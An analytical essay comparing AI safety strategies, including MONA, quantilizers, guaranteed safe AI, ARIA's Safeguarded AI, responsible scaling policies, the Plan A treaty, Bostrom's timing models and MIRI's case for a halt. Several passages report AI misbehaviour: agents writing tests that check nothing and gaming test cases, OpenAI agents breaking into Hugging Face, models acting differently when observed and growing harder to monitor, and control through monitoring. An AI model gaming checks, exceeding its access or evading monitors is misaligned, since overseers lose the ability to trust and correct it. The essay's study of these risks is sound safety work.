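Under MONA, an agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing tests that impress the overseer but check nothing. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an easier problem, since everything the overseer needs to look at is in one place. But that depends on the length of the step, because an agent that works for a day between approvals has plenty of time to prepare a cheat and carry it out. MONA also limits only the planning that a model learns from reward, and a language model may already have learned to scheme by imitating people.

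### Choosing from the best of a trusted range

Unlike MONA, which changes what an agent learns, Jessica Taylor's proposal changes how an agent chooses its actions. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky had criticised under its earlier name. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A maximiser always picks the action with the highest score, so if the most profitable trade would crash the market, it will choose that trade.

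Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades professional traders make. It ranks the trades by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, in proportion to how often the professionals would choose it.

This limits the harm even if nobody can define harm. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and c(a) its cost in ways the score leaves out, where c is never negative. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer has to divide each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. Its expected cost is therefore

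(1/q) × [the sum of γ(a) × c(a) over the best fraction]

which can't be more than 1/q times the same sum over all actions. In other words, the expected cost rises by at most a factor of 1/q.

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If the average professional trade does $5 of damage to other people, the average quantilizer trade does at most $500. If one professional trade in a billion sets off a crash, at most one quantilizer trade in 10 million will. The harm reaches these limits only if all the harmful trades are among the most profitable 1%. Unlike Bengio's guardrail, the quantilizer doesn't need a description of the harmful event.

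Developers already do something similar when they have a language model write 100 answers and keep the one that scores best. An answer can be chosen only if the model writes it, and the chance of that in 100 tries is at most 100 times the chance in one try. So the same bound holds, with the model's own answers as the trusted distribution.

The main weakness is that the bound on harm also limits usefulness. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does about as well as the best of 100 attempts by the people it copies. That would make it an excellent trader, but it won't cure a disease that no research group has been able to cure. If people would find the cure once in a trillion attempts, q would have to be around one in a trillion for the quantilizer to be likely to find it, and the bound would then permit a trillion times the ordinary harm.

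The factor also grows when the quantilizer makes a series of choices. Three decisions in a row, each with q = 0.01, can multiply the expected harm by up to 100³, or a million. A developer can avoid this by applying the method once to whole plans, but then the system can only choose from the best 1% of plans that people would have made.

The method also depends on the trusted distribution being safe. A language model that imitates people will sometimes imitate criminals, and after reinforcement learning it no longer really imitates people. For long, open-ended tasks, even a tiny chance of an enormous disaster can make the expected harm high before the quantilizer multiplies it. The method suits tasks that people already do safely and that are worth doing somewhat better.

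### Proof before action

Aguirre wants developers to give a quantitative guarantee of a system's limits and justify it. David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a general way to do this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components: a world model that describes how the system and its surroundings behave, a safety specification that states what must or must not happen, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as a limit on a probability.

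Suppose an AI controls part of a power grid and has to keep its frequency near a target. In a very simple world model, the controller halves any deviation each second, and outside disturbances add at most 10 units in that time. The specification requires that the deviation never exceed 20 units. If it is at most 20 now, it will be at most 10 + 10 = 20 a second later, and the same argument applies to every later second. This proof covers every sequence of disturbances the model allows, whereas testing could check only some of them.

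But if a storm can add 15 units a second, the deviation can climb towards 30, and the grid could fail even though the proof is correct. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which asks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which asks whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. A proof provides only verification, relative to a model, so validation still depends on human judgement.

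For a real controller, which may be a neural network, nobody could write the argument by hand. An AI can instead search for a "certificate", a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. In the grid example, the certificate is the range from −20 to 20, since anyone can confirm that the deviation never leaves it. People have to trust the small program that checks the certificate, but not the AI that found it.

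### How Safeguarded AI changed its plans

The largest attempt to put this into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, and its original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would check the AI's proposals before they took effect. By April 2025, nine British teams were working on quantitative guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

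That November, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose, and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do most of what the programme needed, and that he would probably have rejected every team that applied for the money.

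ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the original plan depended on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which ARIA now considers "falsified" by events. In the new programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann had by then succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser.

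The programme now aims to make society harder to attack. It is paying eight projects £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's favoured example in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which sets out ARIA's case for the work, compares the ambition to the effort to fix the world's computers before the year 2000.

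The new plan is a sensible use of the money, but it is a different project. A gatekeeper would have limited what a general AI could do, whereas a verified firewall protects a water plant from an AI that nobody has limited. One advantage is that the new plan doesn't need AI companies to co-operate. One of the funded aims, containing AI agents, is closer to the original purpose, and OpenAI's trouble with its sandbox in the summer of 2026 suggests a need for it. ARIA changed course because AI was advancing faster than the institutions that would have had to require guarantees, not because guarantees had turned out to be impossible.

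### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

The usual objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has a world model good enough to prove anything important about. Physicists can describe a pendulum precisely, but nobody can describe a city, a cell or a person reading an email that well. Average accuracy in a model learned from data doesn't solve this. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is safe to plan with. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, plan evaluation or execution, and can persist when the model updates itself.

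Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and can include cautious assumptions where there is uncertainty. The grid's engineers could allow for disturbances of 15 units instead of 10 and prove a weaker limit of 30. This works as long as they know roughly how large the disturbances can get. If they allow for too much, they can't prove anything useful.

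*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn models that can be formally analyzed from the start, and cites earlier work in which researchers measured how far a simplified model departed from the full one. The paper is largely a research agenda. A measured error is also reliable only for the situations in which it was measured, and an AI that does new things will tend to move outside them. As a partial remedy, Ammann's thesis includes comparing observations with the model while the system runs and switching to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. This helps with a power grid, which usually has a safe state to return to, but would not help with an engineered virus after its release.

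AI's recent progress in formal proof has strengthened the case for guarantees, though mostly for software. Engineers have known for years that verified software can be very secure. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. But the effort of verifying a system grew quickly with its size, so few people did it. AI models that can prove research-level theorems may remove that obstacle. The world model is also much less of a problem for software, because the code being verified is itself a precise text, although a proof about code can still miss a fault in the chip that runs it.

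Dalrymple also sees proof as a better way to train AI. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases in them, as the models in Farquhar's experiment learned to do, but a proof has to cover every case. An AI could still satisfy the checker by proving a statement that is true but too weak to matter. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still read and understand.

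Better provers do much less to answer the original objection, because a proof can show what follows from a model of the physical world but not that the model is true, even if AI helps people write bigger models. Engineered systems such as power grids and supply chains are the most promising cases outside software, since people designed them and have measured how they behave. A general AI mostly produces advice, text and scientific ideas. Their effects depend on people and biology, and no one can yet state the assumptions a proof about those effects would need. The new thesis suggests that verification in epidemiology and climate science may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

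## Building general AI in stages, with stopping points

People who favour staged development assume that a limit that works on this year's models may fail on much stronger ones. They want developers to build general AI, and many eventually want superintelligence, but with stops along the way so that people can deal with the dangers of the next step before taking it. They disagree about who should call a stop and what should trigger it.

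| Who sets the stop | What triggers it | When work resumes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company | Its own tests suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold | When the company has the matching safeguards | Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks |
| Governments, by treaty | AI reaches an agreed capability ceiling | When the parties raise the ceiling together | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
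| Whoever controls the first AGI | The system is ready to deploy | When more delay would cost more lives than it saves | Bostrom's timing models |

### Stops that companies set for themselves

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of conditional promises that if a model became able to do something dangerous, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. For example, if a model knew enough biology to help someone make a weapon, the company would have to do more to stop people from misusing the model or stealing its weights (Anthropic, 2026). The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, since it was hard to say what models several generations away would need.

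A company that works this way doesn't have to predict when a danger will arrive, or put safeguards in place before it needs them. This worked fairly well for a while. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models, including classifiers that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed Anthropic's example. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks by law.

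The policy also implied that Anthropic would stop developing and releasing stronger models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. One reason was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

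Cost was another reason, since one company could afford ASL-3 but perhaps not the levels above it. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company had hoped governments would step in before it reached this point, but the US government mostly hadn't. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

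Another argument for the change, which Williams and Freund report, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, who had argued for tool AI in 2012, led the work on the new version.

Under that version, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but many of the stronger measures are now only recommendations for the whole industry. Instead of promising to pause, the company promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it publishes a list of safety goals that it doesn't regard as binding. It also replaced its thresholds for automated AI research with a single, higher one. Previously, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable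 level. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, and reaching it commits the company only to pursue the relevant goals on its list. That threshold may be close, given the recent speed-up at Anthropic that Cotra described, although Cotra compared the pace with the previous year, not with 2018–2024.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. The promise was weaker than they believed, because since the policy's second version a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But Williams and Freund note that the company let people think the commitment was binding. They still prefer an honest retreat to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept, though they point out that governments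 would notice if a leading company stopped work because of the danger, whereas few people will react to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead.

Such frameworks seem to work when a safeguard is practical for one company to adopt alone, which is also when a pause is least likely to be necessary. They are easy to change, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between February and early July.

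OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best example so far of a company threshold triggering a stop. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the company as being unable to "rule out critical cyber capabilities". Its framework therefore required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading company has publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. Further tests confirmed the suspicion, and according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening its protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the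 release on 3 September.

So the threshold worked, in that OpenAI noticed the danger, delayed the model and improved its safeguards. But the episode lasted less than four weeks, and the company moved most of the freed computation to other models. Around the time of the release, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. About 24 hours later, as The Stack points out, OpenAI announced that it would offer Astra to selected customers and all paying subscribers within days.

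A company can also release a strong model only to selected customers at first and widen access later. This reduces misuse and gives defenders time to repair their systems. It does not address how the model behaves inside the company. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap because they also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks.

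### Stops set by treaty: Plan A

A treaty could remove the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for retreating, because rivals would have to stop at the same time. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. This group of forecasters, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Plan A is also a scenario, but the group offers it as a recommendation. In it, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor not listed as an author, explains the reasoning.

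| When | What happens | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2020s | The United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and stop AI from automating AI research at full speed | Ending the race |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate | Fast progress without loss of control |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses when AI is about as capable as the best human experts | Using that AI to solve alignment |
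| Around 2040 | Governments give aligned AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and coups, while people still make policy | Protecting the world from war and from a collapse of the deal |
| 2040 or later | The AI systems develop superintelligence | The remaining benefits |

Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models throughout, and everyone in the world could use them. The contributor expects the economy to grow by more than 100% in some years. Every American would receive a dividend, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. Voters would therefore have to put up with much less under Plan A than under a ban on advanced AI.

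The long pause comes near the human level because the plan's authors think AI could by then do most of the research on alignment, while people could still contain it. Methods that more or less work on current models might still work at that point. If they don't, the plan relies on "control", which means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. The systems would run in sealed data centres, where AI from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did and refer anything suspicious to people. The contributor admits that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

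Some of these measures would conflict with the plan's economic aims. For example, under the plan, each data centre's connection to the outside world would be so slow that copying a model's weights over it would take decades. If the weights took up 10 terabytes and copying them took 20 years, the centre could send out only about 16 kilobytes per second, or fewer than 3,000 words of text. That might be enough for a research site, but a centre serving millions of customers would need a much faster connection and other ways to protect the weights.

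The contributor allows about ten years for the alignment work but puts the handover around 2040, which would leave only about five. That makes the 2040 date hard to take as a schedule. The essay says people should give the AI systems until 2100 if they need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe.

However, the plan can't wait that long before the handover. Treaties can collapse, as New START, the last major agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, did when it lapsed in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine led to its suspension. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until a laboratory could do it with too little hardware for inspectors to notice. The authors also expect inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which a government could use for a secret project.

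They estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate depends heavily on how fast the project's algorithms improve. With 1.5% of the chips, it would have to become about 67 times more efficient to match a project that used all of them. That would take less than four years if algorithms improved by a factor of three per year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. A small, secret team would probably progress more slowly, and it would need to surpass past projects to gain a decisive advantage, but it isn't clear that these obstacles would delay it long enough to be safe.

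Plan A includes several fallbacks. If AI systems escaped or nearly escaped, people would offer them deals instead of treating them purely as enemies. If the agreement broke down, the United States and China could destroy each other's chips. The authors consider a separate "Plan S" the most promising alternative to Plan A. It would have all major countries ban AI research for an unspecified time, and computer scientists would come to regard such research much as biologists regard human cloning. Progress would be at least ten times slower. But Plan S would provide no dividend to keep voters happy and no near-human AI to work on alignment, and it would give secret projects more time to catch up.

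An obvious criticism is that the treaty would come too late. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete kept growing tenfold a year during two years of negotiations, agents that can now do a week's work could do about two years' work by the signing. The ceiling might then have to start near the level where the pause is expected under Plan A. The authors could reply that the agreement would still be useful, because the pause matters more to their plan than the gradual rise before it.

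Critics also doubt that the two governments would agree. The contributor thinks China would gain from an enforced tie, since it is behind, and that the American government would accept one after enough frightening incidents. The argument about China is plausible, but the one about the United States assumes that its leaders will fear AI more than losing their lead. In the story, they are wise enough to do so only because the contributor wrote them that way.

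Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, worries about what would happen if the deal later collapsed. Plan A limits what companies may train but lets the number of chips keep growing. A race after a collapse would therefore start with far more computing power than one without the treaty, and could be much faster and more dangerous. Researchers would know more about alignment by then, though, and the threat to destroy each other's chips might deter both sides. The added knowledge may well matter more than the added speed, but a collapse after years of building chips and little progress on alignment would be very bad.

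The pause also depends on getting honest research on how to make AI trustworthy from AI systems that people don't yet trust. Plan A would begin with tasks where the systems' honesty matters less, and use the results to check the systems on harder tasks. This is sensible, but people would still have to recognise a good alignment proposal. METR's staff examined tests designed by AI and found none of them useful, so models still need to improve a lot in at least one part of safety research that requires judgment.

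### A short stop just before deployment

Nick Bostrom also wants a pause, but a much shorter one, and he would reach it sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today.

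His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If P is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, it raises expected remaining life when

(1 − P) × life expectancy afterwards > life expectancy now

Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy today at 40 years, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live an average of another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years. The condition becomes (1 − P) × 1,400 > 40, so P must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

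That startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. More importantly, most people who want to delay superintelligence don't want to give it up forever, so Bostrom's fuller models also consider launching later. Every year of waiting reduces P through safety research, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. If P starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is

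t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40 per year) and m₁ the death rate after it (1/1,400). If this gives a negative number, the best time is now. The table shows the result for several combinations.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
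| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety research makes almost no progress, and unnecessary after a year or two if progress is very fast. The longest delays make sense when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high.

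Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady safety progress. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with the research. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower as the easier problems run out.

For instance, the risk might be 20% when AGI is ready, 10% three months later, 5% after another year, and then fall by a tenth each year. The first three months remove 10 percentage points of risk, while in Bostrom's model fewer than 1% of people die in that time. The next year is also worth waiting for. But a further year would reduce the risk by only half a point, while more than 2% of people would die, so the best pause lasts about 15 months. Because the fastest safety progress begins only when AGI exists, it can even be better to hurry towards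 AGI and then pause, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also prefers a pause that depends on test results to one of fixed length. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. If systems don't improve between tests, one with a 95% risk would almost never pass three in a row, but a system with a 20% risk would pass all three 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. The tests therefore identify the most dangerous systems quickly but do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

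Bostrom's models overstate how many people would die during a delay, because they use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The real rate is about 0.75%, since most people are young or middle-aged. If the rate starts there and rises slowly as today's people age, the best delay in the case with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about ten years instead of eight months. The 15-month pause in the example with early, rapid progress would stay about the same. So the argument for a short pause depends on whether safety research would speed up and then slow down as Bostrom expects, which can't be tested yet because no AGI exists.

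Hurrying also makes it harder to stop. The pause Bostrom finds most attractive is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This requires no new law and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leaders are at most a few months apart, so such a pause could be shorter than his models recommend. For a longer one, he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. He is wary of broader moratoriums because they might push the work into secret military programmes, become permanent, or let chips and algorithms improve so much that AI advances explosively afterwards.

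Many people will object to the ethics of Bostrom's analysis, which leaves out everyone who might be born in the future. Counting them can justify a far longer delay, as Bostrom showed in 2003, but he leaves that perspective to later work. His results therefore offer very little guidance to people who care about future generations.

Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a patient decides only for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people. Bostrom accepts that their interests differ, since the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. He thinks giving extra weight to people who are worse off would usually favour an earlier launch, but this doesn't give anyone the right to risk the lives of people who would rather wait.

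Most people would also refuse a gamble with a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before. But if the value declines as much as the health research he draws on suggests, the highest acceptable risk of death in the simplest model would fall only to about 93%. Either people are badly wrong about their own interests, or adding up years of life leaves out much of what they care about, such as their children surviving them.

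Bostrom agrees that waiting would do much less harm if effective treatments for ageing arrived before superintelligence. Plan A relies on similar medical progress. Its human-level AI would cure diseases during the pause, and the contributor expects people to have conquered ageing well before 2100. If that is right, a long pause would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's main models imply.

### Whether each stage prepares people for the next

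Staged development makes sense only if people learn enough at one stage to manage the next. There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic developed better classifiers because its policy required them, and OpenAI used Astra's delay to test new protections.

The evidence on oversight is more worrying. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew partly on 25 interviews with experts and set out how people might lose the ability to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate what went wrong. The institute then tracked the problem in its tests of new models and, according to The Stack, found Astra more opaque than its predecessors. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening,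 some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) points out that a model can become harder to monitor and still be safer overall. If an older model misbehaves in 1% of its tasks and monitors miss 10% of those cases, 0.1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If a newer model misbehaves in 0.5% of its tasks and monitors miss 30% of those cases, the share rises to 0.15%. With slightly different numbers, it would fall. But people need good monitoring to find out whether it is rising or falling.

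This affects the three designs differently. A company that relies on thresholds needs its tests to show what a model can do and would do, but models sometimes behave differently when observed. Anthropic's laboratory trial suggests that the tests may also be too slow, even when a model's behavior doesn't change under observation.

Plan A is more vulnerable because people would have to supervise near-human AI for years, partly by reading its written reasoning. Plan A predicts that this reasoning will stay readable once companies no longer have to race. That may be right, since developers could choose training methods that keep it readable, even if performance suffered. But the treaty would start with whatever models the race had already produced, so the longer governments wait, the more work researchers would have to do during the pause to make the models' reasoning readable.

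Having the real AGI might teach researchers less than Bostrom expects. If they can't tell what the system is doing, the burst of safety progress at the start of the pause could be small or illusory, and passing a test would be weaker evidence of safety. Under his formula, an early launch is best when waiting adds little safety, which is hard to accept if waiting adds little because nobody understands the system.

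Governments or companies could make it a rule to raise the ceiling, or release the next model, only if monitors catch at least as large a share of the new model's misbehaviour as they did of the previous model's. This wouldn't require anyone to define AGI or agree on the probability of catastrophe. Judging by AISI's evidence, some of the strongest models of 2026 would probably have failed this test.

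## Views that reject the intermediate options

Some people would halt AI development well before AGI, and others would go on to build it. A third group thinks ordinary laws and institutions can cope with AI, so developers need no special path.

### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once hoped to design a safe superintelligence, now wants governments to stop everyone from building one. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. On the book's website, in *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

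*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's reasoning in more detail. A model's goals come from training rather than being written in by its developers. Training sets hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the model will do in a new situation. Companies already fail at problems that should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, such as stopping their models from lying to users, cheating on tasks and following prompts designed to get around their rules. The hardest problems will probably appear only in much stronger systems, when people may be unable to recover from a failure.

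That last step rules out staged development. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people could investigate and the company could pause some of its training. If a superintelligence broke out, there might be nobody left who could do either. Suppose development goes through ten stages with a 5% chance of serious failure at each, and people can recover only from failures in the first eight. The chance of a failure they can't recover from is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Being careful in the early stages lowers that figure only if the lessons learned there still apply in the last two, and MIRI's case depends on the premise that they mostly won't apply.

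The case for rejecting the intermediate options does not require near-certainty of disaster. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Far higher risks are acceptable in Bostrom's models because they include only the years of life that people alive today stand to gain or lose.

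Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Supporters of Plan A disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about the third, since they expect near-human AI to do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because it might then produce superintelligence within months or a few years.

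The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Hugging Face attack was a hard-to-miss warning that came while people could still stop the systems involved, and staged development depends on warnings like this. But AISI found that newer models are getting harder to monitor, so at least some oversight methods don't carry over well from one generation to the next.

### What a halt would leave alone

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the ban they want needn't take away modern chatbots or shut down the self-driving car industry. For most people, the main effect would be that "ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often". The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would cap the size of new training runs and restrict research into better algorithms, but let people keep using existing AI.

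MIRI and Aguirre would both keep narrow systems such as AlphaFold, cap computation and block superintelligence, but they disagree about large general systems that stay passive. Aguirre would license some of these, and Bengio wants to build one. MIRI's treaty would prohibit any that needed a training run above its cap, even if the resulting system could only estimate probabilities.

The treaty also became dated quickly. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it would preserve "current, safe AI applications". A year later, current applications include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI delayed because of its hacking ability. A halt agreed now would either keep models that MIRI might not call safe or take away products people already use. Scher and colleagues did warn that progress could make the treaty less effective. They also admit that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead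 and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the current race creates more.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence appeal that both tool advocates and supporters of a halt could sign. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

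A preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It also says AI tools may bring great health and prosperity. This wording makes the prohibition much narrower than MIRI's.

| System | Under the Statement | Under MIRI's draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A narrow model such as AlphaFold | Permitted | Permitted |
| Continued use of existing chatbots | Permitted | Permitted |
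| A new, very large model that only answers questions | Permitted unless it is superintelligent | Prohibited above the cap |
| AGI that matches skilled people but doesn't far exceed them | Apparently permitted | Prohibited |
| Superintelligence | Prohibited until both conditions are met | Prohibited until people can build it safely |

How much the Statement would prohibit depends on what counts as "development". Many leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so a strict regulator could treat each new model as a step towards it and stop most of their work. A lenient regulator could wait to intervene until a company was about to train a superintelligence. The Statement also doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

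In an Asia Times article, one signatory describes the Statement on Superintelligence as a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners requested in 2023. But the ban could be lifted under certain conditions, so someone who favours staged development could also sign the Statement. The public seems sympathetic. A commenter on plex's (2025) forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*, cites a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development.

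### The companies' case for building AGI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the fullest recent defence of building AGI. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), he has compared the AI he expects to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and has repeatedly warned that it might exist by 2026 or 2027. He wants to build it anyway, and has explained why in two essays.

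One argument against the intermediate options is that people will die because of the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to this reasoning in both Amodei and Bostrom because nobody has asked the people whose lives would be at risk. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. This is a good objection to letting a company decide, but people would still die because of the delay, and nobody has asked the sick whether they consent to waiting.

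Amodei also believes that if careful developers hold back, less careful ones will take the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. MIRI accepts much of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a halt has to be global, while Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead, restrict chip exports and seek safety agreements with China. So on this point, MIRI and Amodei disagree mainly about what China would agree to and whether anyone could check that it complied.

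He also argues that developers learn how to make AI safe by working with the strongest models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

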